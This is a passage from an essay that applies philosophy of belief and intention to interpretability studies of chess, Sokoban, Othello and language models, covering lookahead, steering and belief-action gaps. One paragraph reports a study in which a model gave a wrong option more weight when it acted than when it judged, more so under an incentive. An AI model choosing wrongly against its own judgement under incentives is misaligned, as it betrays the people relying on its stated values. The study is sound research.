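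What a state represents affects what one could say the model believes. A state that represents "the first line ended in this sound" is about text that already exists. It could guide the next line, just as a chess network's representation of a defended pawn can guide its next move. A state that represents "this line will end in 'night'" is about a word the model has not yet written. Choosing the earlier words would count as lookahead only if a state of this second kind guided the choice.

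### How far the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui comes from where each team requires an intervention to have an effect. Maar and colleagues accept successful steering at either the rhyme word or the line break as evidence of forward planning. They could steer every model they tested at the rhyme word, but found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui require an effect at the line break to claim a handoff to a new planning site. They found one only in Gemma3 27B, but they didn't test Gemma2 9B. The two teams' results largely agree on the models they both studied.

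Size doesn't explain the pattern well. Gemma2 9B responds at the line break, while a Llama-3 model almost eight times as large does not. Ma and Rui leave open which differences in design or training are responsible.

The two teams that tested for backward planning in verse disagree more seriously, because both studied Qwen-3 models, but their tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so that only the wording of the second could suggest the rhyme, and looked for any improvement over chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, and tested whether a line written for the new rhyme worked better than the original. The steering could have supplied enough information about the rhyme to hide a modest contribution from the wording. A model that starts the line with little preparation and adapts only its last few words might therefore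 pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

That account fits the late influence of the attention heads in Gemma2 9B and the occasional "night" features in Qwen-3, but it may not cover every model. In one couplet by Gemma3 27B, steering changed the most likely word right after the opening "Now". This shows that the rhyme can affect the start of a line, but it doesn't show that the new opening makes the rhyme easier to reach.

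The best evidence for planned verse in these open models comes from Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. When Maar and colleagues steered them only at the line break, the results on their planning tests were close to those from steering at the rhyme word. Gemma3 27B could also get the rhyme from the last word of the first line. It still rhymed when they blocked its attention to either that word or the line break, and rhymed poorly only when they blocked both. Its second lines led most reliably to the rhyme when it could attend to both.

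## Can a network represent the better action and not take it?

Some language models carry information about a coming rhyme at the line break but don't seem to use it there. A state that never affects what a system does can't play belief's role in guiding action. But people sometimes act against what they believe, through weakness of will or habit, and we don't usually conclude that they never had the belief. So if a network represents one action as better but takes another, the representation might still be a belief, depending on why it didn't determine the action. Two groups have studied such failures closely, one in Leela's chess network and one in a language model that navigates a grid.

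### A mate that the last layer gives up

In one chess puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next move. Leela's network gives this capture a probability of only 5.8 per cent, and its top move is to retreat the queen to c8, which loses. Yet when Sandmann and colleagues read out the network's move probabilities layer by layer, the capture ranked first after every layer except the last. Its probability peaked at 88 per cent after layer 12, two layers before the end.

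The method relies on the way each layer updates the list of numbers *h* for a square. It does so in two steps:

*h* → N(α*h* + A(*h*)), then *h* → N(α*h* + F(*h*)).

Here A is what attention adds, F is what the small network for that square adds, α is a constant, and N rescales the numbers. To read the preferences after a given layer, the researchers set A and F to zero in all later layers, so that those layers only rescale the numbers before the output stage. They trained nothing for this purpose. A trained readout would have learned to imitate the network's final choice, hiding the disagreements they were looking for.

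They call a position a *forgotten puzzle* if the right first move is the network's top choice after some earlier layer but not in its final output. They collected 8,648 of these from Lichess, using a difficulty filter like the one in the original lookahead study. They also required the full network to assign more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later moves once the right first move had been played, so the network can play the rest of the winning line and misses only its first move. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks.

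The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the puzzles where the network represents the winning move but does not play it. In 68.3 per cent of these puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

### The lookahead still works

The network seems to look ahead in forgotten puzzles too, so its earlier layers were probably not just lucky. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original lookahead tests on these puzzles, they found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could predict the square of the player's next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

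The attention test is the most informative here. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, the researchers cut the single attention weight that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. The probability of the capture fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. So lookahead was still raising the probability of the capture, which was the right move, even though the network played a different one.

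The researchers counted lookahead as present if patching the later move's square did more damage than 95 per cent of patches to random squares. It was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test. In 2,068 of those, the right move still ranked first after the second-last layer. Cutting the one attention weight removed it from first place in 29.9 per cent of these cases, while cutting all the other weights in the same head did so in 9.8 per cent. Cutting both the one weight and a similar link in the next layer, which partly acts as a backup, did so in 44.4 per cent.

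These figures are minimums, because the information could also travel by other routes. Even so, in many puzzles the earlier layers might have favoured the right move without lookahead.

### What the network's own evaluation adds

In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head, which evaluates positions, gives the right move a better chance of winning than the move the network plays. The network therefore appears to represent the right move as better even when it plays the worse one.

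However, the researchers got these estimates by making each move and running the network on the new position. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, the network gives Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning after the capture, but only 1.4 per cent before it. Across all forgotten puzzles, the average estimated chance of winning rises from 21.6 per cent before the right move to 75.6 per cent after it. In solved puzzles, it is already 63.0 per cent before the move. So when the network has to choose a move in a forgotten puzzle, usually neither the value head nor the policy indicates a clear win. A weaker human player might similarly recognise a won position when someone sets it up, but miss the win one move earlier.

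The low estimate before the move is not an independent judgement either. The value head learned from games in which Leela chose the moves, so it estimates how well Leela will do, including its likely mistakes. Write π(*m*) for the probability that the network gives to move *m*, and V(*s*, *m*) for the value after that move. The value of position *s* should then be roughly

V(*s*) ≈ Σ_*m* π(*m*) · V(*s*, *m*).

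In forgotten puzzles, the network gives the right move an average probability of 16.9 per cent, and the chance of winning after that move is about 76 per cent. The move therefore contributes 12.8 percentage points, more than half, of the 23.0 per cent chance of winning that the formula predicts. The formula would predict a higher chance of winning if the network gave the move more probability.

### Caution in the late layers

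Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They took measures of concepts such as king safety from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them. For a concept *c* and layer ℓ, this is

Δ*c*_ℓ = Σ_*m* π_ℓ(*m*) · [*c*(position after *m*) − *c*(position now)].

In ordinary positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They put less weight on attack.

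To test whether this caution causes the errors, the researchers used positions from ordinary games to calculate a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats. They then steered the network by subtracting this direction after layer 13, and it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of steering raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, well above the results for random directions.

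However, steering does more than recover answers the network had already found. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the separate collection that no layer had solved before. Steering seems to make Leela play more boldly in general, which helps with puzzles. The researchers found that the direction partly just favours captures, checks and sacrifices, but most of the safety-related directions worked better than this alone would predict.

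They also tried steering as early as layer 2, by increasing the weight on threats to the opponent's king. In the puzzles where this recovered the right move, about three quarters of that move's gain in log odds still arose in the last layer, as expected if steering mainly stops the last layer from lowering the move's odds. But no one has yet explained in detail how the late layers favour safe moves.

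### Why training doesn't explain the error

Leela's network was trained to imitate a search, so it might choose quiet moves in these positions only because the search does. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. The right move received 93.1 per cent of the search's visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of puzzles.

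So if these positions had come up in training, the network would have been pushed towards the solution, but most of them probably never did. In 77.5 per cent of the puzzles, the second-last layer's preferences were closer to the search's than the final output's were. A likely explanation is that the network learned to be cautious because caution works well in most games, and it stays cautious in unusual positions where caution is wrong.

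Leela would nevertheless play much worse without its last layer, which raised the rating from 1,670 to 2,268 in the tournament between cut-off versions of the network. The second-last layer ranked the right move first in only 76.7 per cent of the solved puzzles, so the last layer corrected roughly 5,500 of them. It also replaced the right move with a wrong one in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles.

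*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a paper about AI agents that check their own work, helps explain how a valuable layer can fail so regularly here. It points out that a checker's overall record is a poor guide to how often it is right when it overrules the rest of the system, because those are only the cases where the two disagree. The last layer may be right to overrule earlier ones in most games and still be wrong about a whole class of sacrifices.

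With its search switched on, Leela chose the right first move in 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles when the search was limited to eight positions, and in 99.1 per cent when it was limited to 2,048. Once the search tries the sacrifice, the value head usually correctly rates the resulting position as good.

### Is an earlier layer's preference a judgement?

The layer-by-layer preferences are partly an artefact of the method, which is a reason to doubt that the network judges one move to be best and then plays another. Leela never plays a move from layer 12. Later layers use the activations from that point for further computation, and those activations look like a choice only because the researchers sent them to the output stage early. Similarly, we wouldn't call the intermediate numbers in a half-finished sum the calculator's earlier opinion about the answer.

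The earlier layers also play weakly, as their tournament ratings show. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, that capture already ranked first after the first layer, which can hardly have calculated a mate. The next three moves were other queen captures, all of which lose. The network probably favoured the right move at first because it was a capture. More than three quarters of the solutions in forgotten puzzles are captures, so when moves are read from over a dozen layers, a preference for captures will have many chances to match the solution by accident.

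Later in the same puzzle, the capture's probability rose from 60 to 88 per cent at layer 12, where the best-known lookahead head operates. Together with the attention results, this suggests that lookahead often adds support for the move. The network computes evidence in the move's favour, but its final choice doesn't follow that evidence. It is much less clear whether the network ever represented the move as best.

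### Measuring the gap between belief and action

In a language model, researchers can check more directly whether an action fits what the model represents. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to cross a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, collecting a key and passing through a locked door to reach a goal. At each step it received the current map, wrote out its reasoning and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

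They first estimated what the model took its situation to be. Probes read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and these readings gave a probability *q*(*s*) for each possible state *s*. Next, they estimated how much the model valued each state. They assumed that it tends to choose actions leading to states it values highly, and fitted values *g* that made its actual choices as likely as possible:

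P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(*g*(T(*s*, *a*))),

where T(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the model takes action *a* in state *s*. The expected value of an action under the decoded belief is then

E(*a*) = Σ_*s* *q*(*s*) · *g*(T(*s*, *a*)).

The *belief-action gap* is the difference between the best available action's expected value and that of the action the model took:

R = max_*b* E(*b*) − E(*a*).

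Suppose the probes give a 70 per cent chance that the model is on square A and a 30 per cent chance that it is on square B, and that it can go up or right. The values of the states it would reach are as follows.

| Action | From A | From B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 1 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 |

If the model goes right, the gap is 3.1 − 2.2 = 0.9. If it goes up, the gap is zero, even if it is really on square B and should have gone right. In that case, it acted sensibly on a false belief.

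The researchers also measured how much the model would gain by knowing its state for certain. In the example, it could then go up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. The gain would be 4.3 − 3.1 = 1.2.

### Better choices from a vaguer belief?

Okcu and colleagues compared the actions the model took after reasoning with those it took when they forced it to answer at once. The averages over all decisions were:

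| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted the decoded belief better, although that belief had higher entropy, meaning that its probability was spread more widely over different states. In states that were not in their training data, the probes identified the exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13.1 per cent afterwards. So reasoning may help the model to act on the belief it already has about where it is, but it doesn't seem to make that belief more precise.

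But the less certain probe readings after reasoning may not mean that the model's picture has become vaguer. The probes read the last three tokens of the prompt before reasoning, and the last three tokens of the reasoning afterwards. By the end of its reasoning, the model is about to name an action, so those last tokens may carry information about the action while the model keeps information about its location elsewhere.

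### How much of the gap is measurement error?

A bigger worry is that the estimated values predict the model's actions poorly. On states held back from the fitting, they predicted 29.2 per cent of actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four possible actions. When the model seems to choose a lower-value action, the researchers may only have misjudged what it values. The gap may also have shrunk after reasoning partly because the value estimates fitted better.

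The size of the fall in the gap is also hard to interpret, because Okcu and colleagues fitted the values before and after reasoning separately, and a difference of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both. A simple change of scale probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, since the estimated value of knowing the state rose while the gap fell.

Errors in the probes seem less important. In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning, the gap still fell from 0.514 to 0.288.

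As another control, the researchers fitted the values to a perfect planner's actions instead of the model's own. In a related experiment with a four-room grid, this raised the accuracy from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The model's activations can therefore support an almost perfect choice of action, even though the model often chooses differently. Some of this difference in accuracy is expected, because a perfect planner's actions depend on the state in a regular way, while the model's are partly random and so harder to predict from any set of values.

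The gap is also a poor test of whether a model represents a better action than the one it takes. The values come from the model's own behaviour, so a mistake it made consistently would look like a preference and produce only a small gap. The measure can detect only actions that depart from the model's usual pattern.

### Walking into walls

Some evidence doesn't depend on the value estimates. Okcu and colleagues describe three decisions in which the model moved straight into a wall. When they showed it the same map and asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes. The model could therefore get this information from the map, but they asked in separate runs, so it may have done so only because it was asked, and not when it chose its move.

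In 46 other decisions, the researchers asked the model six questions after each sentence of its reasoning, about the walls on all four sides, the key and the door, and also forced it to name an action. Its preferred action changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer becoming right or wrong. It switched from one of the best actions to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it answered all six questions correctly. The model can evidently turn to a worse action without losing track of its immediate surroundings, but the questions don't cover the route to the goal, and it may have had a false belief about that.

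*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in medicine. Given one hazardous and one harmless clinical case, a probe on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B would rank the hazardous one higher about 98 per cent of the time. The model's written answers flagged only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. These figures measure different tasks, so the paper shouldn't subtract one from the other. Ranking two cases is easier than deciding whether a single case is hazardous enough to flag. The probe also learned from labelled examples what counts as hazardous. But the model missed more than half of the hazards, so it made poor use of information that a simple probe could find.

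### Changing the reasoning and changing the activations

To find out what controls the model's choice, Okcu and colleagues first changed its written reasoning. They combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different action. When they forced the model to answer, it gave 60 to 67 per cent probability to the action from the transplanted reasoning, and only 13 to 17 per cent to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt.

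The researchers added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases if that probability was at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6 per cent of cases.

Editing activations worked much less well. The researchers edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where they could read how close the model was to a settled decision. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than a random direction. Replacing the entire state of those tokens with the state from another decision produced the other decision's action in 20.8 per cent of cases.

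Written words can affect the model only through its activations, so these results don't show that it follows its words and ignores its internal states. The two kinds of edit also differed greatly in how much they changed. A new sentence enters at the first layer and affects every later layer, and in the one-sentence experiment it also names the action. The activation edits changed only a short stretch of text at a particular layer, so the model could still recover the original information from the activations that weren't edited.

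These experiments also changed a state that reflects how settled the decision is, which is not a belief about the grid. To test whether belief guides action, one would have to change the model's representation of a wall or of its own position and see whether it took the action that suited the change. These experiments did not do that, though Bush and colleagues did something close to it in Sokoban.

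### Outweighed or bypassed

A smoker may believe cigarettes are ruining her health and light one anyway because the craving is stronger. Her belief still has some effect, since without it she might smoke twice as much. A man who knows his office has moved may drive to the old building one morning out of habit. His belief about the new address has no effect on his route that day.

The smoker's belief is *outweighed*. It inclines her towards the better action, but something else inclines her more strongly towards another. The driver's belief is *bypassed*, because it plays no part in that choice at all. Both people do something that doesn't fit what they believe, so their behaviour on one occasion may not tell us which is which. In a network, two interventions could:

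- **Remove the state.** If something else outweighs it, the better action should become even less likely. If the network bypasses it, nothing should change.
- **Weaken the rival influence.** If the state is merely outweighed, the better action should now win more often.

Sandmann and colleagues in effect did both. When they cut the link that carries information about the later move, the right move often became less likely. When they steered the network away from caution, it usually played the right move. So in many forgotten puzzles, caution outweighs Leela's lookahead.

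The language model's failures, especially its moves into walls, look more like bypassing, but nobody has run the tests that would confirm this. The state might not exist until someone asks about the wall. Agolli distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information that shapes its conclusions, and the information it can use to assess its own work. A correct answer about a wall shows that the model can use the map to answer a question, but not whether the map affected the move.

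The difference matters for belief because a state's action-guiding role depends on how it generally inclines a system to act. Stalnaker's account requires an inclination, and a stronger inclination can override it without removing it. An outweighed state can therefore still be a belief. A bypassed state can also be a belief if it guides the system on other occasions, as the driver's belief will when he tells a visitor where to find him. But if a system always bypasses a state, that state does not play the action-guiding role, however accurately a probe can read it. The rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3 32B may be an example, since changing it hardly ever changed the rhyme.

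### Is this weakness of will?

Philosophers usually define weakness of will as acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what would be best overall. They have long disputed whether anyone can do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Socrates denied it, and so did the twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare argued that the purpose of judging that one ought to do something is to guide conduct, so a person who sincerely makes the judgement will act on it if she can. He explained apparent exceptions as people who can't help themselves, or who only mean that others would call the action right.

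J. L. Austin's best-known counterexample is a diner who takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert that contains exactly one for each guest. He may be acting against his principles, but he helps himself calmly, without losing control.

If Hare is right, Leela's final move shows what it judges best, assuming it judges anything, and the earlier layers can't show otherwise. But his argument covers only judgements about what to do. A belief that there is a wall on the left, or that a rook could give mate on h4, is not by itself a judgement about what to do, so even on Hare's view a system could have such a belief and act badly.

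Donald Davidson thought that weakness of will is possible, and defined it as intentionally doing one thing while believing that one could do another and judging that the other would be better *all things considered*. He contrasted this overall judgement with the more limited judgements we make while still weighing the reasons for each option. Leela's lookahead resembles the limited kind. It supports the sacrifice, but no known state in the network represents the sacrifice as the best move overall, and the value head doesn't register a clear win until the move has been played. Leela is more like a cautious player who notices a sacrifice, doesn't trust it and plays safe than one who is sure of it and loses her nerve.

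The language model's moves into walls don't fit Davidson's definition well either. Hitting a wall isn't tempting, and the model's correct answers about walls are not judgements that another move would be better. The moves are more like the driver's absent-mindedness.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to weakness of will because it compares a model's moral judgements with its own choices in the same situations. When the model had an incentive to do wrong, it gave the wrong option a weight of 0.44 when acting and 0.26 when judging. In matching situations without the incentive, the weights were 0.28 and 0.16. The model acted worse than it judged even without the incentive, which widened the difference by only about 0.05. The model deliberated before judging but not before acting, which may explain much of the difference. Only the increase from the incentive looks like giving in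 to temptation.

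## Is a represented future action a belief, a prediction or an intention?

Most of the states described so far concern what the network itself will do, such as where Leela will put its rook, which way the Sokoban agent will push a box, or how Claude will end its line. This makes it harder to call them beliefs, because a state that settles what a person will do is usually an intention. The tests for guidance can't rule this out, since intentions also guide action in line with their content. Such a state might instead be only a prediction, like an onlooker's guess about the network's next move.

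Researchers readily switch between these descriptions. In a single caption, Bush and colleagues explain that an arrow shows where the Sokoban agent "expects" to step, and that the agent does not "plan" to step onto a square with no arrow.

### The shopper and the detective

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists will match. But suppose the man's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine. If the detective wrote "butter", he should correct his list. The shopper can't fix his mistake by crossing out "butter", because the mistake was in what he bought.

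According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*. The detective's list is supposed to match the world, as a belief is, whereas the world is supposed to match the shopper's list, as it is with an intention. Frost (2012) draws the same contrast between mistakes of judgement and mistakes of performance.

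Wording alone doesn't always show the direction of fit. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" is probably estimating her chances, but Anscombe points out that she could be announcing a decision. Anscombe would ask her why. "Because I haven't studied" gives evidence for a prediction, while "because I want to annoy my father" gives a reason for acting. This test can't be used on Leela, which can't answer such a question.

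Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) gives a version of the distinction between belief and desire that doesn't depend on conversation. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person who has it perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to survive and dispose the person to make p true. Researchers can look for the same difference in a network by giving it a state that conflicts with its input and watching what changes.

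The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) mentions the idea that an intention guides and controls the thing it represents. By contrast, a belief that it is raining leads a person to take an umbrella but has no effect on the rain.

### What an intention does after the decision

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes intentions by their effects on later thought and action, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the main ones. For example, a woman who intends to catch the nine o'clock train has to work out how to get to the station. She turns down a breakfast invitation for nine without weighing its merits, because it conflicts with her plan. On the way she checks the time, and hurries if she is late. She may expect side effects, such as wearing down her shoes, without intending them.

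These effects all require the intention to last, so it is hard to attribute intentions to Leela's network. As Jenner and colleagues ran it, the network keeps no record of earlier positions, so whatever it computes when choosing the knight's move is gone when it chooses the rook's move.

When two chess partners alternate moves and may not consult each other, one might sacrifice the knight because she expects her partner to see the rook mate. She can't intend the rook's move, because it isn't hers to make, so her state is a prediction. The Leela network is in much the same position with respect to its own next turn. It will probably find the mate because its parameters stay the same. That makes a prediction that it will do so reliable, but doesn't make the prediction a commitment. So if the state at h4 represents the rook's later move at all, it is more like a belief than it first appeared.

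The Sokoban agent does carry its internal state from one move to the next, and its routes have several of the effects that Bratman describes. When Bush and colleagues marked a corridor entrance as a square the agent would later step onto, the agent pushed a box out of the way. The marked route gave the agent a problem to solve and ruled out leaving the box in its way. The agent also found another route when a wall appeared across the planned one.

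In a language model, by contrast, attention lets a state at the line break affect every word of the next line, as a lasting intention would.

Okcu and colleagues measured something like commitment in the language model that crosses a grid. They repeatedly interrupted its written reasoning and forced it to choose a move. They considered the model committed after the last change in this choice. The median commitment point was about halfway through the reasoning, and the choice changed six times on average before then. When the model also stated its choice explicitly, the forced choice had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

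But a stable choice is weaker than commitment in Bratman's sense. Someone might keep preferring the same move because it looks best each time she considers it. An intention would also make her less likely to reconsider, and the experiment didn't test for that.

### Could an intention be a belief as well?

David Velleman argued in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that intentions are themselves beliefs, which would make the contrast between the two matter less. On his account, people want to understand what they are doing. A woman who expects to walk home therefore has a motive to do it, since she would be puzzled to end up somewhere else. She knows that expecting to walk home will help make it happen, so she can form the expectation without first gathering evidence. Velleman argues that her intention is this self-fulfilling expectation.

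In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler also identify intentions with beliefs, but they emphasize that the belief rests on practical reasoning, meaning reasoning about what to do. Schwenkler supports the view with the example of someone who intends to go to a conference in February, and so books a hotel there and keeps those days free. These preparations make sense only if the person believes they are going.

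Bratman's main objection is that people can intend to do something without believing they will do it. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, recalls two of his examples. One man intends to move a fallen tree from his drive but doubts that he is strong enough. Another intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home but knows how absent-minded he is on his bicycle and has no settled belief that he will stop. Both seem to be ordinary intentions. But Holton notes that Bratman then has to explain how intentions help people coordinate their plans and why a person's intentions should be consistent with each other.

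Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, holds that intending to do something always involves a belief that one will do it, but that the intention is not even partly that belief. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, philosophers widely accept that an intention must meet some condition on belief as well as have the power to motivate.

The Sokoban experiments can't settle this dispute. When the agent clears a corridor it will walk through, its planned route serves as a premise, much as the February trip does when someone books a hotel. Velleman could attribute this to a belief, and Bratman could attribute it to a plan.

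Even if Velleman is right about people, his argument doesn't apply to the Sokoban agent without further evidence, because it depends on a desire to understand oneself, which nobody has found in the agent. Marušić and Schwenkler's version requires practical reasoning, and the evidence for that is also weak, since the agent seems to check whether a route works but not how long it is. On Clark's view, researchers who found an intention would still have to look for a separate belief that accompanies it.

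In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Ruth Millikan described representations that both describe a situation and direct action. A honeybee's dance shows where there is nectar and also sends other bees to it. The bees don't have to combine a belief about nectar with a desire for it, because the same signal informs and directs them. Millikan thought such representations more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, but she suggested that they include human intentions, which direct what people do and describe a future on which they can base other plans. A Sokoban arrow fits her description well, since it indicates where a box will go and helps to send it there.

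A serious objection is that far too many states would count as both describing and directing. The metal strip in a thermostat bends when the room is cold and switches on the heating, so it could count as describing the temperature and directing the heater. If any state with a regular cause and a regular effect belongs in this category, putting a network's state there shows little about what that particular network has learned.

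Stalnaker's account requires a belief to serve whatever desires its owner has, which is also a reason not to call the descriptive half of such a state a belief. The dance can send bees to the nectar, but a bee that needed to avoid that place couldn't use the dance to stay away.

Millikan also has a theory of meaning, which the philosopher Grindrod has applied to the words that language models produce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that this theory, even if correct, can't justify attributing mental properties to the models. We can know what a representation is about without knowing whether the system believes it, intends it or neither.

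### Four things a planner might represent

"The network represents the future" can mean several things, and the state is more naturally called a belief in some of these senses than in others. The table gives an example of each sense from the chess, Sokoban and rhyme studies.

| Content | Chess | Sokoban | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| How things stand now | A rook defends h7 | There is a wall here | The first line ended in this sound |
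| What another party will do | The pawn will capture on g6 | No other party | No other party |
| What would follow if the system did this | A rook on h4 would give mate | This route would hit a wall | A line ending in "rabbit" would rhyme |
| What the system will do | The rook will go to h4 | The box will go right | The line will end in "rabbit" |

States that represent the present have the direction of fit of a belief. The best example in chess is the feature in Leela that marks squares defended by an enemy rook, because Leela became less likely to capture on h7 when Lin and colleagues copied the feature to that square. But a rook that defends h7 could capture a piece that lands there, so the feature may also carry information about the consequences of a move.

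An opponent's reply would be the clearest case of a belief about the future. A player can't decide what her opponent will do, only try to predict it correctly, and whether a sacrifice works often depends on the reply. The evidence here is weak, because although probes can read the reply from Leela's activations, patching the reply's square, when it has a separate one, has little effect. Jenner and colleagues also cut the link that carries information from the player's second move to the reply's square, which had even less effect than cutting the link to the player's first move in the same puzzles.

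Cruz warns that patching can miss effects spread over several parts of the network, so Leela may use this information in a way these methods can't detect. Even if it does, the information may not be a belief about an opponent. Leela's network learned from games that an earlier version had played, and it receives no information about who the opponent is. It may represent the best reply in the position, which is a fact about chess rather than a prediction about a particular opponent.

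A game in which other characters move by themselves might provide better evidence of belief. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the player. If one of the agent's internal states encoded a ghost's next move, and changing that state made the agent choose a route suited to the newly encoded move, the state would be a clearer example of a belief than any Sokoban arrow.

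A planner most needs conditional beliefs, which are about what would follow from an action. "If the rook went to h4, it would give mate" is true or false whether or not anyone plays the move, and deciding to play it doesn't make the mate work. The test in which Jenner and colleagues blocked the later consequences of the player's second move suggests that Leela uses information about what that move would achieve.

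The test doesn't show that the information guides the choice, because the researchers removed it and put nothing in its place. To show that, they would have to make the network represent a different consequence, such as an escape square for the king, and see whether it then preferred a different first move.

Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to this in Sokoban. They reversed the negative activations that mark a blocked route, and the route usually persisted. But this result is more informative about how a conditional belief might shape a plan than about how it would shape an action.

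The successful edits to routes and rhymes mostly changed states that represent what the system will do. In Sokoban, these include the box routes, because a box moves only if the agent pushes it. These states are more naturally described as intentions, unless Velleman's view is right. The "a"/"an" cases in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* are harder to classify. When a model represents "accountant" before writing "an", the state might represent the noun it will write next, or it might be the model's answer to who handles financial records, which can be mistaken in the way a belief can.

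### A network that keeps track of a board

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Claude's rhymes alongside a network that plays the board game Othello, and calls the rhyme word a "goal state". The Othello network's best-studied states, by contrast, represent the current board. They guide its moves, but nobody has shown that it plans.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

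Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, and training didn't reward good play. The model's most likely next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. They then trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent, so it had not simply memorised the games.

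Probes could recover the board from the network's activations. The best misread 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network. These probes were moderately complex, and simpler ones misread more than 20 per cent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simpler probes did badly because they looked for black and white discs, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the other player. Simple probes that look for this distinction are right more than 99 per cent of the time.

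Li and colleagues then altered a single disc in the network's representation of the board and checked which moves the network favoured. If *N* moves were legal on the altered board, they took the network's *N* most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. These edits reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well for boards that could never arise in a real game, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

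Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding one vector to the activations *x* at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*p*_*d*,

where *p*_*d* is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength. When they changed a disc's owner, errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They describe the purpose of the edit as making the model "believe in an altered board state".

That wording is more defensible here than it would be for a planned rhyme. The network's moves changed to suit the new board, even when that board could not have appeared in training. The state also has roughly the direction of fit that Smith expects of a belief. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer and the next layer changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit in later layers. The network still had access to the real list of moves, and the altered state reverted to match it. The Sokoban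 agent also tended to abandon a bad route when researchers stopped enforcing it, but it switched to a route that worked better, not one that better matched the facts.

Other networks seem to learn the board too. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025). *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the original network as updating its internal board first, then using it to work out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often has the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because it uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. Editing the network's internal board still worked in those positions, with 0.11 errors on average.

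The main doubt is whether the Othello network acts in more than a very limited sense, since it only outputs legal next moves and doesn't select moves in order to win. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses this network as its main example of internal representation, but argues that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act.

### Is the rhyme word only primed?

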